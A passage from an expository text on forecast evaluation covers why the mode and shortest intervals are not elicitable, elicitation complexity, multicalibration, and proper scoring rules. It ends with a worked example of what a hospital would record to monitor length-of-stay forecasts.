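Central banks forecast modes. The Bank of England's inflation report gave the mean, the median and the mode (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*). The mode satisfies Osband's condition, since two distributions with the same peak still have that peak when mixed. But Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable if the true distribution can have any density at all.

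Mode forecasts are difficult to monitor because a density's peak can be high and still contain almost no probability. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, except that the density doubles in a strip 0.001 wide around 7. The mode is in that strip, but each outcome has only a 0.02% chance of landing there, so 250 outcomes would all miss it 95% of the time.

Real distributions rarely have such spikes, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved that the problem remains even for smooth distributions with a single peak. If a density is almost flat between 0 and 10 and very slightly higher at 3, a scoring function for the mode must give the forecast 3 a better expected score than 7. If the slight rise is at 7 instead, 7 must get the better expected score. But as both densities become flatter, they approach the same uniform distribution, so the two forecasts must have the same average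 score over the whole interval. Repeating the argument for other intervals and other pairs of forecasts shows that the score can't depend on the forecast at all. A similar argument rules out an identification function.

Assuming that the distribution is symmetric and checking the mean instead of the mode would be risky for inflation, because a bank that publishes both presumably thinks they can differ.

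*On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) proves that companion forecasts don't make the mode elicitable either, if the companions have identification functions. The proof uses distributions made of separate humps, where each companion puts one linear constraint on the humps' heights. With ten companions and twelve humps, the heights can still change enough to make a different hump the highest while all ten companions keep their values. A monitor who sees only the companions therefore can't tell that the mode has moved.

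The usual substitute for the mode is the modal interval, the interval of a fixed width that has the highest probability. It has a scoring function, which is 0 if the outcome lies inside the forecast interval and 1 otherwise. But Dearborn and Frongillo showed that it has no identification function either, even when it is forecast together with finitely many other statistics. A monitor can therefore rank two forecasters of the modal interval but can't run the standard absolute test on either one alone.

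The ranking may not be very useful. Heinrich simulated samples from a distribution with two peaks of different heights and chose the interval with the best average score in each sample. For each of six widths, the chosen interval was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, fewer than the roughly 500 expected from picking a peak at random.

If the outcome is a count, such as a number of days, the scoring problem does not arise. The score that is 0 for an exact hit and 1 for a miss is strictly consistent for the most likely count, and essentially no other score is.

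### Prediction intervals

Many forecasters publish a range, such as a 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature. An equal-tailed interval leaves 5% on each side, so its endpoints are the 5% and 95% quantiles and it is easy to check. Its usual score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 10 to 20 degrees scores 10 if the temperature is 14 and 70 if it is 23. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* shows that this is essentially the only suitable score that stays the same when the forecast and the outcome shift by the same amount.

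The shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability sounds useful because it is as precise as possible, but it isn't elicitable for the kinds of distribution that occur in practice. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) finds that this is true whether the forecaster has to name one shortest interval or all those that tie. Osband's condition doesn't reveal the problem. If two distributions have the same shortest interval, every shorter interval contains less than 90% under both, and therefore under their mixture.

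A monitor can still count how often outcomes fall inside the stated interval. This tests whether the interval contains 90% of the probability, but not whether a shorter interval would too.

### Counting the companions

Lambert, Pennock and Shoham suggested in 2008 asking how many numbers a forecaster has to report for someone to score the report and compute the statistic from it, instead of asking whether the statistic is elicitable. This number is the statistic's elicitation complexity.

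The definition needs a restriction on the reports. A single real number has infinitely many digits, enough in principle to encode a whole distribution, and with such codes every statistic would have a complexity of 1. Lambert and colleagues required each reported number to be elicitable by itself. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, required only that the report as a whole be elicitable and have an identification function. They found these values:

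| Statistic | Elicitation complexity |
|---|---|
| Mean, quantile | 1 |
| Variance | 2 |
| ES | 2 |
| Weighted average of ES at k different levels | k + 1 |
| Any statistic of an outcome with n possible values | At most n − 1 |
| Entropy of a continuous quantity | Infinite |

ES has an elicitation complexity of 2 because it is the lowest expected score of a scoring function for VaR. In general, if a scoring function elicits k numbers, its lowest expected score usually has a complexity of k + 1, counting those k numbers and the lowest expected score itself.

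A statistic can have a complexity of 1 without being elicitable, as the square of the mean does. It isn't elicitable because an outcome that is always 1 and an outcome that is always −1 both have a squared mean of 1, while their equal mixture has a squared mean of 0. Its complexity is still 1 because a forecaster can report the mean and the user can square it.

An absolute test can require far fewer companion statistics than a comparative one. Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved a conjecture of Frongillo and Kash about central moments, which are averages of powers of the deviation from the mean. To test one forecaster's fourth central moment, which is often used in measures of heavy tails, a monitor needs only that forecast and the mean, but to rank two forecasters with a scoring function, the monitor needs at least four numbers from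 each. For the nth central moment, the test still needs two numbers while the ranking needs at least n, so the gap grows without limit.

In banking, both sides of the dispute could use the same pair of forecasts, because pass-or-fail tests and comparisons each require only VaR in addition to ES. For other statistics, a monitor who has stored enough for pass-or-fail tests may later find that the records are not enough to compare forecasts.

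These counts assume one outcome per distribution. If the monitor gets two independent outcomes from the same distribution, half of their squared difference has the variance as its expected value. The variance is then a mean, so its complexity falls to 1. Frongillo and Kash note that such scoring functions require much more information. A factory can get the second outcome by testing two items from the same batch, but a bank has only one loss per day.

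### Forecasts that hold within groups

An average error of zero over the whole record can hide errors that cancel. A hospital might predict stays that are too short for elderly patients and too long for everyone else. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires that, within every group on a chosen list, the statistic computed from the outcomes of cases that received the same forecast equals that forecast. Checking by group also exposes a forecaster who ignores information about the case.

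Noarov and Roth (2023) conclude in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild technical conditions, a continuous statistic can meet this standard if and only if it is elicitable. A statistic is continuous if a small change in the distribution changes it only a little.

The proof uses Osband's condition because grouping cases with the same forecast mixes their distributions. If the statistic isn't elicitable, a perfect forecaster will fail on some data set, as the perfect ES forecaster did when the supervisor pooled the trading days.

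Whether any variance forecast can pass depends on which groups are checked. Suppose half of all patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two, so the variance is 0 for each kind of patient and 0.25 for both together. A forecaster who says 0.25 for everyone passes a check on the whole hospital, though the forecast is wrong for every patient. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that no variance forecast passes when the list of groups includes each kind of patient as well as the whole hospital, because the forecast would have to be 0 for the separate groups and 0.25 for the whole hospital.

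The continuity condition also matters. The mode isn't continuous, and a perfect forecaster of the mode passes when cases are pooled, because pooling distributions with the same peak leaves the peak in place. But the mode is still not elicitable, and a monitor has no standard way to check whether the pooled cases peak where the forecaster said.

Noarov and Roth found that among distortion risk measures, a large family that includes ES, only the mean, the quantiles and two technical variants of quantiles can be multicalibrated on their own. ES can be multicalibrated together with its quantile. The forecaster reports both, and the monitor pools only cases that share both numbers. Pooling those cases does no harm.

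They also gave a procedure for building such forecasts. For an elicitable statistic, it finds a group and a forecast value where the average of the identification function is far from zero, moves the forecast for those cases to a better value, and repeats. Each correction lowers the average score, so the procedure has to end. For a pair of statistics, it alternates between the two forecasts. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) covers a stricter standard, under which the group may differ from one forecast value to the next.

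Forecasting companion statistics as well increases the number of cases needed. For a mean, the number needed to learn a multicalibrated forecaster grows with the cube of the required accuracy, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also covers other elicitable statistics. Lu and colleagues proved that for k statistics in a chain, each defined relative to the ones before it, the number grows with the power k + 2, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about 8 times as many cases for a mean, 16 times for VaR with ES, and 32 times for mean, variance and skewness together. The power rises with k because the cases have to be sorted by the full set of forecasts. If each forecast can take ten values, there are ten cells for one statistic and a thousand for three.

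These figures apply to learning a forecaster from data, which is a separate problem from checking a finished one. But a check by group also has to divide the record. If a bank splits its 250 days into ten groups, each has an average of 0.6 exceptions, so one year of data is far too little to check ES by group.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A forecaster who reports a full predictive distribution has also reported every companion statistic. The monitor can score the distribution with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 30% scores 1.20, and one who gave it 10% scores 2.30.

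For an absolute check, the monitor can use each outcome's rank within its forecast distribution. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the distributions are right, so over 1,000 outcomes, each tenth of that range should contain about 100 ranks. If outcomes are normal and the forecaster understates their standard deviation by 20%, the top and bottom tenths will contain about 153 each.

A forecaster who reports a full distribution has to assign a probability to every possible outcome, and the monitor has to store the distribution. That takes n − 1 numbers per forecast for an outcome with n possible values, and a long list of quantiles or a large set of simulated scenarios for a continuous quantity.

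Testing the whole forecast distribution also doesn't show whether any one statistic is right. Suppose a bank's forecast is right except that losses beyond the 97.5% VaR are ten times as large as it predicts. Those losses were already in the most extreme tenth, so the rank check's ten counts don't change, though ES is badly wrong. The logarithmic score changes, but only on the 2.5% of days with an exception, and ordinary variation on the other days can easily hide the difference. Conversely, a forecast that is wrong about small gains and losses fails the rank check even if its VaR and ES are perfect.

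The crude forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution would pass the rank check too.

### What a hospital would have to record

Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that plans its capacity from forecasts of how long patients will stay. Two groups of patients can have the same average stay and the same variance even if one includes a few people who stay for months. The hospital therefore wants the mean, the variance and the skewness.

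Storing only the skewness forecasts would mislead the monitoring team. Suppose 80% of patients stay 2 or 4 days and the other 20% stay 9 or 11, with equal probability in each group. The correct skewness forecast is 0 for every patient, but the pooled stays have a skewness of 1.25. If the team also stores the mean forecasts, it can separate the patients expected to stay 3 days from those expected to stay 10 and see that each group has a skewness of 0, as forecast.

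For each patient, the record needs at least:

- the forecasts made on admission, including every companion, and the version of the model that made them
- the groups the patient belonged to at that time, such as ward, age band and planned or emergency admission
- the length of stay, or a note that the patient is still in hospital

Long hospital stays enter the record later than short ones, whereas a bank's large losses are recorded as promptly as its small ones. If a hospital team checks January's admissions at the end of February using only patients who have gone home, it leaves out the longest stays, and forecasts that are too low look fine. The team can avoid this by first checking a forecast whose outcome is known by a fixed date, such as whether a patient will stay more than 14 days. The average stay of January's patients isn't known until the last of them leaves.

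Event probabilities are also easier to check when outcomes are discrete. Hospital stays come in whole days, so a correct 90th percentile of 12 days may be exceeded by only 7% of patients, and a simple count of exceedances would make the forecast look too high. A forecast probability of staying more than 12 days can be compared directly with the share of patients who do.

To plan for the worst cases, the hospital might forecast the average stay of the longest-staying 10% of patients. This is ES at α = 0.1, and it has to be forecast together with the 90th percentile. Suppose the two forecasts are 18 and 12 days. The ridge statistic is then 0.1 × (18 − 12) = 0.6 for a patient who stays 12 days or less, and 0.6 − 8 = −7.4 for one who stays 20. In a group of 50 patients, about five will stay longer than the 90th percentile. That is roughly the number of exceptions a bank has in a year, so checks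 on small wards will find only large errors.

If staff want the most likely day of discharge, the team can compare two models by how often each predicts the right day. But the team can't tell from one model's hit rate whether that model is good, because a perfect forecaster might be right 60% of the time for routine operations and 10% for strokes.

The hospital also has less evidence than the number of patients suggests. A bank knows Monday's loss before it forecasts Tuesday's, but the hospital forecasts the stays of Tuesday's admissions long before Monday's patients have gone home, and an influenza outbreak can lengthen all their stays at once. The binomial distribution would then understate how much the counts vary by chance, and the team would raise too many false alarms.

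Full distributions would take little space to store in this case. If the model gives a probability for each length of stay up to 59 days and one for anything longer, that is 60 numbers per patient, or 1.2 million a year for 20,000 patients. The team could then compute any companion statistic it later needed. It would still have to choose its checks before looking at the outcomes, because every extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm.
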